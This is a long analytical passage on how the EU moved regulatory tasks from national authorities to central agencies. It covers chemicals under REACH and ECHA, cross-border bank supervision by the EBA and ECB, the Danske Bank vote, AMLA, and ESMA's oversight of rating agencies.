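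Experience outside Europe also suggests that dividing the work among countries was not the main problem. The United States had a federal chemicals regulator, but it too was only starting to gather data on existing substances, through an initiative to finish testing 2,800 high-volume chemicals by 2004. The Commission observed that "not one country has yet been successful in overcoming the huge gap" in knowledge.

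The task was also too large for better coordination alone. The EU listed 141 substances in a little over six years, or about 22 a year. Firms were selling an estimated 30,000 existing substances in quantities above one tonne. At that rate, just putting them all on a priority list would have taken more than 1,300 years. Even if better coordination had made the network ten times faster, listing them would have taken over a century. Weak incentives probably explain part of the delay on the 141, but only a different rule could have dealt with the rest.

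### What REACH cured

In 2001 the Commission planned to put existing and new substances under one system and make industry responsible for the data. That November, the European Parliament voted 242 to 196 in support of replacing the "cumbersome and ineffective" legislation, though it wanted to go further than the Commission (*Human health, environment, sustainable development*, 2001). The EU adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) as Regulation 1907/2006 in December 2006.

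Under REACH, a firm that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit a dossier on its properties and uses, or it may not sell the substance. For existing chemicals, the deadlines ran from 2010 for the largest volumes to 2018 for the smallest. By the 2018 deadline, firms had registered more than 20,000 substances. The Commission had estimated that testing would cost about €2.1 billion in total, which the firms rather than the authorities would pay.

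REACH therefore largely fixed the faulty rule, at least for basic information. For some of the most dangerous substances, such as those that cause cancer, it went further. Once such a substance is on the authorisation list, a firm must justify each use and obtain permission for it. But to impose an ordinary restriction, the authorities must still show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk, so part of the old burden of proof remains.

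REACH did less to fix the coordination problem. It moved the checking of dossiers to a new agency, but national authorities still divide the in-depth evaluation of substances that cause concern among themselves. Each authority now starts with a file that the firms have paid for and has one year from the start of an evaluation to propose any further tests.

### From research unit to agency

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) grew out of the European Chemicals Bureau. In 2001 the Commission proposed to expand the bureau into a "central entity" that would keep the database, carry out spot checks and support the national authorities. Those authorities would still have made most decisions on further testing. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a feasibility study then concluded that an independent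 body had long-term advantages over the alternatives. The EU put the new agency in Helsinki.

ECHA receives the registrations, publishes much of the information in them and checks a sample. If a registration lacks required data, the agency can order the firm to supply it, including by running new tests. National authorities can comment on a draft order, and a committee of their representatives tries to settle disagreements. If the committee cannot agree unanimously, the Commission decides.

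ECHA only advises on restrictions. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a proposal. One committee of experts assesses the risk, and another assesses the social and economic effects. The Commission then decides together with the member states. The work is divided in much the same way for medicines.

### Thin files

Putting the burden on firms created a new problem, because firms could meet a deadline with a poor dossier. The Commission had accepted some risk of this in 2001, when it proposed replacing individual checks with spot checks and computerised screening. Authorities had been checking that each notification of a new substance above one tonne met the requirements, but no authority could do this for 30,000 dossiers. Under REACH, a firm receives a registration number only after its dossier passes a completeness check, which does not cover the quality of the data.

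The law originally required the agency to examine only 5 per cent of dossiers in each volume band in detail. Most of those it examined during the first decade lacked information that the law required. The agency picked many dossiers because they looked deficient, so the share among all dossiers was probably lower, but the problem was clearly widespread. Some firms left out studies, while others argued without enough evidence that data on a similar chemical made a new test unnecessary.

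In 2016 ECHA tightened the completeness check by having staff review parts of dossiers that only software had checked before. In 2019 it agreed an action plan with the Commission to check many more dossiers, and in 2020 the Commission raised the legal minimum share to be checked from 5 to 20 per cent. These measures should catch more gaps, but a firm with a registration number can usually go on selling while the agency examines its file and asks for more information. Firms can therefore still benefit somewhat from delay, as they could under the 1993 regulation.

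### Who punishes the firm

ECHA cannot fine a company that ignores its requests. It has to ask the national authorities to act, because REACH left inspections and penalties with the member states. The Commission had proposed this in 2001 even though it knew that national enforcement was uneven. Studies in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had found high levels of non-compliance with the rules on safety data sheets, the documents that tell users how to handle a chemical. An EU-wide project of 178 companies found that few directly broke the law on new substances, but the companies could not tell whether around 30 per cent of their substances were new or existing.

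Keeping enforcement national had practical advantages. The EU chemical industry included about 36,000 small and medium-sized firms, and many more businesses used its products. Checking these businesses meant visiting sites and taking samples, which national inspectors already did under workplace and environmental law. Similarly, in its plans for authorisation, the Commission wanted member states to decide on uses that mainly affected workers or the local environment, and the EU to decide on products sold across the market.

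The Commission proposed a network of enforcement authorities to limit the differences between countries by spreading good practice and considering minimum criteria for inspections. This became the Forum for Exchange of Information on Enforcement, which is part of ECHA. Its members coordinate inspections and advise on whether inspectors could enforce a proposed restriction. The Forum cannot make a national authority impose a penalty, so enforcement still depends on voluntary cooperation, much as CESR did in securities.

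### A new mandate in 2026

The EU has since given ECHA work under other laws, including those on biocides and trade in hazardous chemicals. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a separate founding law for the agency, whose rules were part of REACH. Negotiators reached a deal in June 2026, and Parliament adopted it that November, according to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), a summary by the Parliament's research service.

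Much of the new law concerns ECHA's finances. The agency gets part of its funding from company fees, which it has struggled to predict. The law merges the agency's three budgets and lets it build up a reserve, initially capped at 10 per cent of its fees and charges. It also brings the committee that assesses the safety of cosmetic ingredients into the agency, and it keeps the Forum's coordinating role.

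In the negotiations, the Commission also wanted each member state to nominate at least two members to the committees on risk and on socio-economic analysis. The final deal requires only one and allows up to three more. A government that sends more specialists still bears much of the burden of work that benefits every member state, although the Council of the European Union's agreed text allows the agency to pay committee members, including employees of national authorities.

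## Home supervisors and losses abroad: banking

A government that assessed a chemical under the 1993 rules paid for the work, while every member state shared the benefit. Bank supervisors faced a similar imbalance, with far more money at stake and much less time. When a bank that operates in several countries gets into trouble, the national regulator of the country where it is established, known as its home authority, has to decide whether to step in. If it waits, other countries may bear much of the loss.

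The EU upgraded banking supervision twice. In 2011 an agency, the European Banking Authority (EBA), replaced the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a network set up in 2004. In June 2012 euro area governments agreed to go much further and give supervision to the European Central Bank (ECB), which took over in November 2014.

### Nine against ten

A supervisor can act before a bank fails by ordering it to raise capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), arranging its sale, or closing it. Acting early is costly at home because shareholders lose their investment and the government may have to contribute money. Waiting gives the bank a chance to recover but risks a more expensive collapse.

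Suppose that intervention costs the home country 10 and prevents losses of 30, of which 30 per cent, or 9, would fall at home. A supervisor that answers only to its own government waits, because the 9 saved at home is less than the cost of 10. It would act only if its own country stood to bear more than a third of the losses. A central supervisor that counts losses everywhere acts, because the full 30 exceeds the cost. Even a competent home supervisor that knew exactly what would happen abroad would wait, so sharing more information with its neighbours would not change its decision.

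The example assumes the home country bears the whole cost of intervening. If foreigners owned 70 per cent of the bank's shares and bore 70 per cent of the cost, the home country would pay 3 to save 9, and its supervisor would act. Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014) model this effect in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*.

In the model, a supervisor learns the probability λ that a bank's investments will succeed. If they do, each euro invested returns R. If they fail, the bank returns nothing and its collapse costs the wider economy c. By closing the bank at once, the supervisor recovers the original euro. For a supervisor that counts everyone's gains and losses, the two choices are equally good when

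λR − (1 − λ)c = 1.

It should therefore let the bank continue only if λ is above (1 + c)/(R + c).

A national supervisor makes the same comparison but leaves out foreign depositors, foreign shareholders and the damage to foreign economies. Shareholders gain most from letting a weak bank continue, since they keep the profit if it recovers and share the loss with others if it does not. Foreign deposits and foreign lending therefore make the home supervisor too lenient, while foreign shareholders make it too strict. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with R = 1.085, c = 0.5 and a bank 90 per cent financed by debt. The first four rows below follow from their figures, and the last two apply their formula to combinations.

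| Bank | Highest probability of failure that the home supervisor accepts |
|---|---|
| All business at home | 5.4% |
| Half of deposits abroad | 7.5% |
| Half of lending abroad | 6.4% |
| Half of shares held abroad | 2.8% |
| Half of deposits and half of lending abroad, all shares at home | 9.6% |
| Half of all three abroad | 5.4% |

The last row limits the case for central supervision. A very international bank can still have an unbiased home supervisor if the gains and losses fall abroad in the same proportion. The direction of the bias also depends on shareholders gaining the most from delay. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could reverse if closing a bank early mainly hurt its borrowers or creditors.

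They tested the model on 55 banks in which authorities intervened between 2007 and 2009, in 15 countries including the United States. To measure how long each supervisor had waited, they used the price of insuring the bank's debt against default, taken three days before the intervention. A high price meant that investors already considered the bank very weak. The price was between 0.84 and 0.98 per cent lower for each extra percentage point of foreign share ownership, and between 0.78 and 1.3 per cent higher for each extra percentage point of foreign deposits or lending.

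These results fit the model, and they held when Beck and colleagues added 40 banks that had not needed intervention, to check whether studying only troubled banks had distorted the findings. But the sample is small, and the pattern became statistically significant only after they allowed for other factors, such as a bank's size and whether the state owned part of it. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

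Central supervision can also introduce errors. Beck and Wagner argue in *Supranational Supervision* (2014) that it is more likely to be worthwhile when a bank failure does a lot of harm across borders and the countries involved are similar. If a failure would do far more harm in one country than in another, a central supervisor that applies one standard to both may act too late in the first and too early in the second.

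### Iceland, Fortis and Dexia

EU law had given home authorities responsibility for much of what their banks did abroad. Under a directive adopted in 1989, a bank licensed in one member state could open branches in all the others. The home authority supervises branches because they are legally part of the parent bank, while the host country supervises subsidiaries, which are separate companies. Before the financial crisis, 16 large cross-border groups held about a third of the EU's banking assets.

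Iceland is outside the EU, but its banks could use the same rules because it belongs to the European Economic Area. They lent heavily abroad and collected many of their deposits through foreign branches, while almost all their shareholders were Icelandic. In the table, this combination produces the most lenient supervisor. Iceland's supervisor intervened late. By then, the three big Icelandic banks were among the four banks in Beck and colleagues' sample whose debt was most expensive to insure. Host countries had little information about the branches and even less power over them. When the banks collapsed in October 2008, Iceland's deposit guarantee scheme could not pay the foreign savers, so in practice the host countries bore the cost. The incentive problem probably explains only part of the delay, because Iceland's supervisor also lacked strength and competence.

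In 2007 the Belgian authorities allowed Fortis, a bank operating in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, to join in buying the Dutch bank ABN Amro, although Fortis already had solvency problems. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors then disagreed about which of them should lead the supervision of the enlarged group. When Fortis ran into trouble in 2008, the three governments first put in money together, but this did not calm the markets, and each country then took over the part on its own territory. Insiders cited by Beck and colleagues say cooperation finally broke down when the finance ministers became involved, which would make sense because by then the question was which country's taxpayers would pay.

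Belgium, France and Luxembourg did manage a joint rescue of Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, in the same weeks. They kept the group together, but they acted only after it had nearly failed, and it needed a second rescue three years later.

CEBS played little part in this. Like CESR, its counterpart for securities, it could advise the Commission and issue guidelines. Eckert reports that CEBS brought together more than 50 national authorities and relied entirely on their resources. Its mandate was also unclear about how far it should deal with crises as well as everyday supervision.

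### What de Larosière proposed

In late 2008 the Commission asked a group chaired by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, how Europe should reform financial supervision. The de Larosière report, published in February 2009, found that national supervisors had often not been frank with one another about weaknesses in their banks. Peer review had not worked, and a host country had no effective way to challenge a home authority's decisions. The committees of supervisors could not agree on common measures even for urgent matters such as short-selling (betting that a share price will fall), because they had no legal power to make decisions.

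The group decided against giving supervision to the ECB, which some of the central bank's own representatives had suggested. It feared that supervision would distract the ECB from keeping prices stable and expose it to political pressure, since rescuing a bank usually involves public money. The ECB would also have to deal with many finance ministries at once. It did not set monetary policy for countries outside the euro, such as Britain, and the treaty barred it from supervising insurers.

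The report instead proposed turning the three committees for banking, securities and insurance into authorities that could make binding decisions in disputes between national supervisors. National supervisors would continue to supervise firms day to day. If a national supervisor persistently failed in its duties and financial stability was at serious risk, the relevant new authority could temporarily take over its work.

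The EU adopted the basic structure, and the EBA replaced CEBS in January 2011. The EBA drafted technical rules, mediated between supervisors and ran stress tests. Eckert notes that it could address decisions to individual banks. But as Beck and colleagues point out, it had no direct supervisory power over banks and could not force a national authority to intervene in a weak bank. The heads of the national supervisors held the votes on its board, including when it later voted on a money-laundering case.

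The EBA could therefore tell a home supervisor about the 21 units of losses that would fall abroad, but the supervisor's own government still gained only 9 from an intervention that cost it 10. Governments had deliberately kept it this way because many regarded banking as too important to hand over and did not want a European body making decisions that could commit their taxpayers' money.

### The bank that passed

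A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe downturn. In July 2011 the EBA published results for 90 banks, which held more than 65 per cent of the EU's banking assets. To pass, a bank had to keep core capital worth at least 5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Eight banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion, according to Agence Europe's *Barnier says stress tests are earnest and credible*.

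Dexia easily passed the 2011 stress test. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011) put its capital ratio at 10.4 per cent in the adverse scenario, more than twice the minimum. Only eight of the 90 banks did better, as FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* pointed out. Dexia had to be rescued that October, and Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for the Belgian part of the bank.

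The Commission defended the test by saying that the market for government debt had deteriorated since July, as Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reported. This was true, but the test's scenario had not included a default by any euro area government, which many investors had come to fear. The test also measured capital, while Dexia's immediate problem was that it depended on short-term loans that lenders no longer wanted to renew.

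A central supervisor using the same adverse scenario, which the ECB had set, would also have passed Dexia, so the bank's rescue does not show that national supervision was the main fault. The follow-up to the test gives clearer evidence of the EBA's weakness. The agency's data came from banks and national supervisors and were not fully comparable across countries. Even when a bank failed, the agency could only recommend that the national supervisor ask for a plan to restore the bank's capital within three months (European Banking Authority, 2011). The German bank Helaba withdrew from the exercise because it disagreed with the method.

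### Spain and its banks

Five of the eight failing banks were Spanish, so the test correctly pointed to Spain, but the shortfall it identified for the whole EU was tiny compared with the sums needed later. In May 2012 Bankia, Spain's fourth-largest bank, asked the government for €19 billion. *Banking union a solution to the euro crisis*, an analysis by the French research institute OFCE, reports that the share of bad loans at Spanish banks rose from 3.3 per cent at the end of 2008 to 8.7 per cent in June 2012, after the property market collapsed.

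Most of Bankia's business was in Spain, so its supervisor had not been ignoring losses to foreign depositors. The danger to other countries came through Spain's public finances. A government that rescues banks has to borrow, and investors may then doubt whether it can repay. If they do, the price of its bonds falls, the banks that own them lose money, and those banks may need another rescue.

This loop had strengthened because banks were retreating to their home countries. In 2005 more than 40 per cent of the government and corporate bonds held by euro area banks and similar institutions came from other countries. By 2011 the share was 23 per cent, according to *Banking Union as Holy Grail* (Howarth and Quaglia, 2013). Banks in Spain and other weak economies increased their holdings of their own governments' debt while foreign investors were selling it.

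### Common money for common supervision

In early June 2012, euro area finance ministers agreed to provide up to €100 billion for Spanish banks. The Spanish government feared that the loan would count as public debt and strengthen the link between the state and its banks. It wanted the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's permanent rescue fund, to put capital into the banks directly.

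Direct rescue would have created a new incentive problem. Suppose a bank operates only at home, and intervention again costs 10 and prevents losses of 30. The national supervisor acts because all the losses fall at home. But if the supervisor expects a common fund to cover 21 of those 30, the home country saves only 9 by intervening, and the supervisor has the same reason to wait as in the first example. Countries that pay into the fund therefore have good reason to want a say in supervision. *Europe's Banking Union*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports Chancellor Angela Merkel's version of this argument, that there could be no funding without "control".

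The leaders of the euro area met on 28 and 29 June, while Italy and Spain were under severe pressure from bond markets. According to the European Policy Centre's *Post Summit Analysis* (2012), both countries pushed hard for direct support to banks. The resulting deal was set out in the Council of the European Union's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012). The Commission would propose a common supervisor involving the ECB. Once that supervisor was working effectively, the ESM "could, following a regular decision, have the possibility to recapitalize banks directly", which allowed direct rescues but did not promise them.

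France, Italy and Spain wanted to move quickly. Howarth and Quaglia argue that the French government, having failed to get as large a rescue fund as it wanted, saw support for banks as another way to reassure investors in the debt of weaker countries. It pushed for a deal by the end of the year that would cover every bank in the euro area. France also wanted wide coverage for a domestic reason, which was that the five very large groups that dominated its banking system would all come under ECB supervision whatever the threshold, while many German banks might not.

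Germany wanted the supervisor to exist before any money was paid out. Together with the Netherlands and Finland, it argued that countries should pay for problems that had arisen under their own supervisors and that the ESM should help only with future ones. Andreas Dombret, a board member of Germany's central bank, warned of "a mutualization of risks through the back door", according to GlobalCapital's *Germany digs in heels on banking union*.

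The German government also tried to keep its savings banks and regional public banks, the Landesbanken, out of the ECB's direct supervision. These banks had close ties to local and regional governments. Critics replied that small, fast-growing lenders had often caused banking crises, as Spain's savings banks had just done. *Internationalized Banking and National Preferences* recounts that Austria's finance minister publicly criticised Germany for trying to shelter small banks, even though Austria had many of its own.

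In December 2012 the governments compromised. The ECB would directly supervise banks with assets above €30 billion or at least 20 per cent of their home country's annual GDP. This was expected to cover about 200 of the euro area's 6,000 banks. National authorities would supervise the rest, but the ECB could take over the supervision of any bank if necessary. Most German savings banks therefore kept their national supervisor, though Germany could not permanently exempt them from ECB supervision.

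In December, before the new supervisor existed, the ESM provided €39.5 billion for four nationalised Spanish banks. It paid the money into a Spanish state fund, which was not the form of aid Spain had wanted. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, insisted that the ESM would rescue no other banks until the banking union was fully working. The finance ministers later agreed on the main features of a direct rescue instrument, to be available once the common supervisor was in place (Mondo Visione's *ESM direct bank recapitalisation instrument* carries their announcement). The governments that paid for the ESM thus obtained common supervision before it could rescue banks directly.

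### Governments or the central bank?

Scholars disagree about who was most responsible for the change. Howarth and Quaglia describe it mainly as a bargain between governments that might have to pay into common funds and governments that might draw on them. They see the Franco-German dispute as continuing an older argument, in which France asked for financial support and Germany for tighter control of national budgets.

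*Changing Banking Supervision in the Eurozone* (De Rynck, 2014) gives the ECB a larger role, as a policy entrepreneur that promotes a solution and waits for, or helps create, an opportunity to get it adopted. In De Rynck's account, the ECB was the first to put forward a plan for central supervision and also took part in the political bargaining. Spain's reluctance to accept a loan to the state created an opening for the plan by drawing attention to the banks' problems as separate from public debt. De Rynck was the spokesperson for Michel Barnier, the commissioner in charge of banking, during the negotiations, which gave him unusual access but may also have led him to emphasise the role of EU institutions.

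In 2009, ECB representatives suggested a supervisory role for the bank, but the de Larosière group turned them down. The same idea succeeded three years later, when Spain needed help and other governments would not pay without control. The crisis and the bargain therefore explain the timing better than the ECB's advocacy does. The ECB's influence is a more convincing explanation of why governments chose it over a stronger EBA, though the law also favoured the ECB. Eckert, drawing on work by Glöckler and colleagues, notes that an existing treaty article allowed governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks, while expanding an agency's powers was legally riskier.

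Events after the pressure eased provide further evidence. In July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and the borrowing costs of weaker countries fell. Howarth and Quaglia argue that this also reduced the pressure on governments to agree on the more ambitious parts of the banking union.

### Supervision by joint teams

The new arrangement, the Single Supervisory Mechanism, consists of the ECB and the national supervisors of the participating countries. All euro area countries take part, and other EU members can join by agreeing to cooperate closely with the ECB. Britain stayed out and worried that the participants would vote as a bloc in the EBA, which continued to write rules for the whole EU. It demanded that EBA decisions also require support from countries outside the banking union, and Germany, the Netherlands and Austria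 broadly accepted this.

When the system started in November 2014, the ECB took over direct supervision of about 130 banks, according to a summary of De Rynck's study. Each bank has a joint supervisory team, led by an ECB official, in which ECB staff work with officials from the national authorities of the countries where the bank operates. The team analyses the bank's accounts and risks and prepares decisions, such as how much capital it must hold. These teams retain the knowledge of the national supervisors, who speak the bank's language and may have followed it for years. But the home authority no longer makes the final decision, so it cannot simply delay action when most of the losses would fall abroad.

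The decisions pass through a supervisory board at the ECB, which is separate from the council that sets interest rates. This separation was meant to answer some of the concerns raised in 2009, but it was hard to fit into the ECB's existing constitution. The Egmont Institute (2016) notes that some of the design choices appeared to conflict with features of the ECB set by the treaties, which the governments did not want to change.

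National authorities still supervise smaller banks day to day, but the ECB licenses all banks and can take over supervision of a smaller one when it considers this necessary to apply its standards consistently. Some banks can influence who supervises them by changing their size. For example, the German state development bank KfW took over assets from its subsidiary IPEX-Bank, which brought IPEX-Bank below the €30 billion limit and back under national supervision.

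### The bills that stayed at home

The ECB applies rules that still differ between countries. The EU's bank capital directive of 2006 let governments choose their own version of the rules on more than 100 points, and later legislation reduced these differences but did not remove them. Eckert therefore describes banking as an unusual case, in which the EU created a strong central supervisor while the rules remained partly national. The ECB also has no general responsibility for checking banks' controls against money laundering, which stayed with national authorities.

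The governments had planned to centralise two other tasks alongside supervision. One was resolution, the orderly winding-up or restructuring of a failing bank. A new agency, the Single Resolution Board, began this work in 2015, with a fund that the banks were to build up to €55 billion. The Board shares its powers with the Commission and the Council, and ordinary insolvency law remains national, so a government can still have considerable influence over what happens to a failed bank.

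Deposit insurance repays savers when a bank fails, which discourages them from all withdrawing at once. National schemes made the 2008 crisis worse. The EU's guaranteed minimum was only €20,000, while some countries offered more than €100,000, so savers had a reason to move their money to the countries with the most generous guarantees. Ireland and Germany then announced guarantees without coordinating with other countries. The EU later raised the minimum to €100,000, but each country's scheme still pays when its own banks fail.

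Several governments opposed even a modest 2010 proposal to let a national deposit insurance scheme borrow from another if it ran out of money. Germany objected that its taxpayers might end up protecting savers in countries with weaker banks. By 2020 the EU had a common bank supervisor and a common resolution system but no common deposit insurance. The ECB can therefore conclude that a bank is failing while a national scheme has to repay the savers. If that scheme runs short, the cost may fall on the same government whose finances the banking union was supposed to protect.

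## Regulators asked to rule against one another: money laundering and securities

The EBA could investigate whether a national supervisor had broken EU law, although it could not order that supervisor to close a weak bank. The agency's staff collected the evidence, and its Board of Supervisors voted on whether to issue a formal finding. The board's voting members are the heads of the national supervisors, so they had to judge a colleague knowing that they might face the same procedure themselves. In April 2019 they rejected a finding against the Danish and Estonian supervisors of Danske Bank, in one of Europe's largest money-laundering cases. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU agency for financial markets, has the same kind of board.

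### Voting on a colleague

Suppose a supervisor thinks it has a one in ten chance of being accused in the next few years, and that a finding against it would do it 50 units of harm through lawsuits, resignations and lost standing. If a strict ruling today would make an accusation 50 percentage points more likely to succeed, the expected harm from a strict vote is 0.1 × 0.5 × 50, or 2.5 units. Stricter supervision benefits the public in every member state, but little of that benefit reaches the supervisor casting the vote. The supervisor will therefore vote against a finding unless it values that benefit at more than 2.5 units.

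The other members would make the same calculation even if the accused supervisor were barred from the vote. They might not if the accused belonged to a body outside the board, or if its conduct was so unusual that no other member could imagine facing the same charge. Supervisors may also have a better reason to vote no. They know how hard it is to recognise a failing bank without hindsight, and may sincerely believe that a colleague made mistakes but broke no law.

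### Danske Bank in Estonia

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired an Estonian bank in 2007 and soon turned it into a branch. Between 2007 and 2015, customers from outside Estonia moved about €200 billion through the branch, around ten times the country's annual output. Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* (2021) describes the whole amount as suspicious. The lawyers who investigated the case for the bank in 2018 gave the same figure for all of these customers' payments, but concluded only that a large part was suspicious, without estimating how much.

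The Danish supervisor, as the home authority, oversaw the branch's management and finances, while the Estonian supervisor had to check that the branch obeyed the rules against money laundering. The Estonian inspectors were close to the customers but had no authority over the head office in Copenhagen. The Danish supervisor had that authority but could easily regard money laundering as Estonia's job.

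Russia's central bank warned about the customers of Danske's Estonian branch as early as 2007. The Estonian supervisor forced Danske to close its high-risk business with non-residents in 2015, according to the law firm Willkie's note *European Banking authority says Estonian and Danish regulators did not violate EU* (2019). In February 2019 the supervisor ordered the branch to stop operating in Estonia, EU Reporter wrote.

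### The vote of April 2019

In September 2018, the Commission and some members of the European Parliament asked the EBA to investigate. The agency needed a panel of its chair and six board members from countries not involved in the case. Its call for candidates "did not generate any interest", according to the European Banking Authority's *Final minutes BoS meeting 19 20 February 2019* (2019), so it had to find members another way. The panel eventually proposed finding that the two supervisors had breached EU banking and money-laundering directives between 2007 and 2014. EBA staff had identified four breaches.

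On 16 April both accused supervisors presented their defence to the board. Thirteen members, including the accused, then voted against the finding, twelve abstained, and only France voted in favour. The minutes of the European Banking Authority's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019) show that the board had earlier in the meeting approved a second term on the agency's management board for Jesper Berg, the head of the Danish supervisor.

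The European Banking Authority (EBA) explained the decision to the Commission in a letter, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17* (2019). Some members accepted that, with hindsight, the two authorities had failed in their supervision, but did not think the failings broke EU law. Many considered the duties in the directives too unclear and conditional to support a finding. According to the minutes, some members also objected to applying current standards to old events. Many thought that the two supervisors had cooperated well, and that EBA staff had relied too heavily on warnings from a country outside the EU. Some would have preferred a peer review, which could criticise a supervisor without declaring that it had broken the law. The one member in favour replied that the procedure was not criminal and would only lead to recommendations for better supervision.

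Berg welcomed the result and argued in the Danish FSA's *Comment EBA investigation* that his authority had followed EU law and that a breach procedure was the wrong tool for events from 2007 to 2014. Valdis Dombrovskis, a Commission vice-president, called the board's inaction "disappointing" (City A.M., *EU needs to overhaul money laundering safeguards, top official says*). Giegold, the Green member of the European Parliament, found it "grotesque" that the two supervisors could vote on their own case (*Danske Bank*).

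After a complaint about the secrecy of the vote, the European Ombudsman concluded in its 2022 *Decision on the European Banking Authority’s refusal to grant public access* that the Danish and Estonian members should not have voted. The EBA replied that, according to the Commission's own advice, the law was not meant to exclude any member from any vote. Since January 2020, rules have required a member with such a conflict to stay out of both the discussion and the vote.

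However, the finding would have lost by eleven votes to one even without the votes of the two accused supervisors. Their votes would have changed the result only if at least eleven of the twelve abstaining members had supported the finding. With eleven more supporters, it would have passed by twelve votes to eleven without the accused supervisors, but lost by thirteen to twelve with them.

### Self-protection or honest disagreement

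Nine months earlier, in July 2018, the board had ruled that Malta's Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit breached EU law in a case about Pilatus Bank. But Malta's member of the board worked for a different authority, so no member had to rule against a colleague's organisation. This fits the idea that members protect one another, though the two cases also differed in other ways. Pilatus had opened only in 2014, so objections about old events and old laws were weaker.

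The European Court of Auditors' *Special Report* (2021) contains more direct evidence. The auditors found written proof that people had tried to lobby members of the Danske panel during its deliberations, and concluded that national interests had influenced the agency's decisions. They also found that the staff had investigated both cases thoroughly and on time.

The Danske decision also weakened later cases, which would have suited supervisors that feared being accused themselves. The Commission had asked the EBA to investigate two more possible failures of money-laundering supervision. The EBA turned down one request after 13 months and the other after 26 because, it said, an investigation had no substantial prospect of success after the earlier decision.

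Doubts about the law probably still explain some of the votes. The directives set minimum standards and left much of the detail to each country, which made it hard to say when a supervisor had done too little. The Commission itself later asked how anyone could hold supervisors accountable under such laws.

Supervisors cooperated more when they did not have to judge anyone. In January 2019 the ECB and the national money-laundering supervisors began operating an agreement to exchange information. During the first eleven months, the national supervisors sent the ECB nothing in the regular annual exchange. In the next seven months they sent 152 sets of information about 110 banks, the Court of Auditors reported. But the agreement did not let the ECB challenge their assessments, which still used different scales and criteria.

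### An authority with its own board

Governments could have changed the EBA's board at the time of the Danske vote, because the EU was completing a reform of its three financial agencies. The Commission had proposed executive boards with a president and three full-time members. Agence Europe's *Agreement in principle in Council on reform* reports that in the Council's version these boards would only prepare decisions for the national supervisors to take. Giegold says Parliament wanted an independent board to decide whenever the supervisors had a conflict of interest, and that governments refused because they thought this restricted their sovereignty. The final reform gave the EBA more work on money laundering but left the national supervisors in control.

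In July 2021 the Commission proposed a separate agency. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024) created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), and the two institutions chose Frankfurt as its seat. eucrim's *Tasks powers and structures of AMLA* describes the agency as intended to overcome weaknesses in the quality and effectiveness of national supervision.

AMLA's executive board has a chair and five other full-time members, who must act independently of governments. The national supervisors sit on a separate general board. When the executive board discusses a firm under AMLA's direct supervision, the member from the firm's home country may take part but must leave before the vote, according to the law's text on Springlex (2024).

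Direct supervision also changes what the board has to decide. When a bank had poor controls against money laundering, the EBA normally had to work through the national supervisor, and its strongest step was to find that supervisor at fault. AMLA will be able to investigate the bank itself, give it binding orders and fine it, so its board can act without finding a national supervisor at fault.

In 2027, AMLA will choose an initial set of up to 40 groups and individual firms to supervise directly from 2028. They will be high-risk financial firms that operate in at least six member states. Danske would have met the geographical condition, but it is less certain that AMLA would have classed it as high-risk. That assessment relies partly on information from firms and national supervisors, and both Danske and its national supervisors had underestimated the danger for years.

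Wahl (2024) reports that AMLA should grow to more than 430 staff over four years, with over 200 working on direct supervision. That is about five for each of the 40 firms it will supervise directly, not counting the national officials who will work with them in joint teams, as they do at the ECB. Under the law that the European Parliament and Council passed, directly supervised firms and some others will pay fees. National authorities will continue to supervise the great majority of firms, and AMLA will oversee how they do it.

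AMLA began work in mid-2025 and took over the EBA's money-laundering tasks at the start of 2026. A timetable by the law firm Arendt, *Regulation on the creation of an EU-wide AML/CFT authority (AMLA)*, lists agreements AMLA had to conclude with the ECB and the EU's other financial agencies by June 2025. AMLA had until July 2026 to draft many of the detailed rules that supervisors and firms will apply. Some proposals for enforcing digital rules already use AMLA as a model, although it had not directly supervised any firm by the end of 2026.

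### One exception in securities

ESMA replaced CESR, the network of securities regulators, in January 2011, as part of the reform that created the EBA. Like the EBA, it could draft technical rules and settle disputes between national regulators. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2014 that ESMA could restrict short-selling in an emergency. But national regulators continued to supervise exchanges, fund managers and listed companies.

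Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, were the exception. ESMA took over their supervision in July 2011 and can fine them. Before the financial crisis, rating agencies in Europe had mostly followed a voluntary code, so few national regulators had an established role to defend. The first EU law on rating agencies, adopted in 2009, gave supervision to national authorities, but they had barely started when ESMA replaced them.

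Other circumstances made the transfer easier. Investors across the EU used the same ratings, so it made little sense for one country to supervise the rating agencies on behalf of all the others. There were few agencies, and the fees they were charged could pay for their supervision. The three largest were mainly American-owned and had given high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, so governments had little desire to protect them.

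Supervision of exchanges and clearing houses was much harder to transfer. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and takes on the loss if one of them cannot pay. If it failed, its home government might have to rescue it, so governments argued that they should also supervise it. Many also regarded their stock exchange as an important national institution.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Journalists had questioned its accounts for years. In February 2019 the German regulator, BaFin, responded to a fall in the share price by temporarily banning investors from betting against the company, and ESMA approved the ban. BaFin also filed a criminal complaint against journalists at the *Financial Times*.

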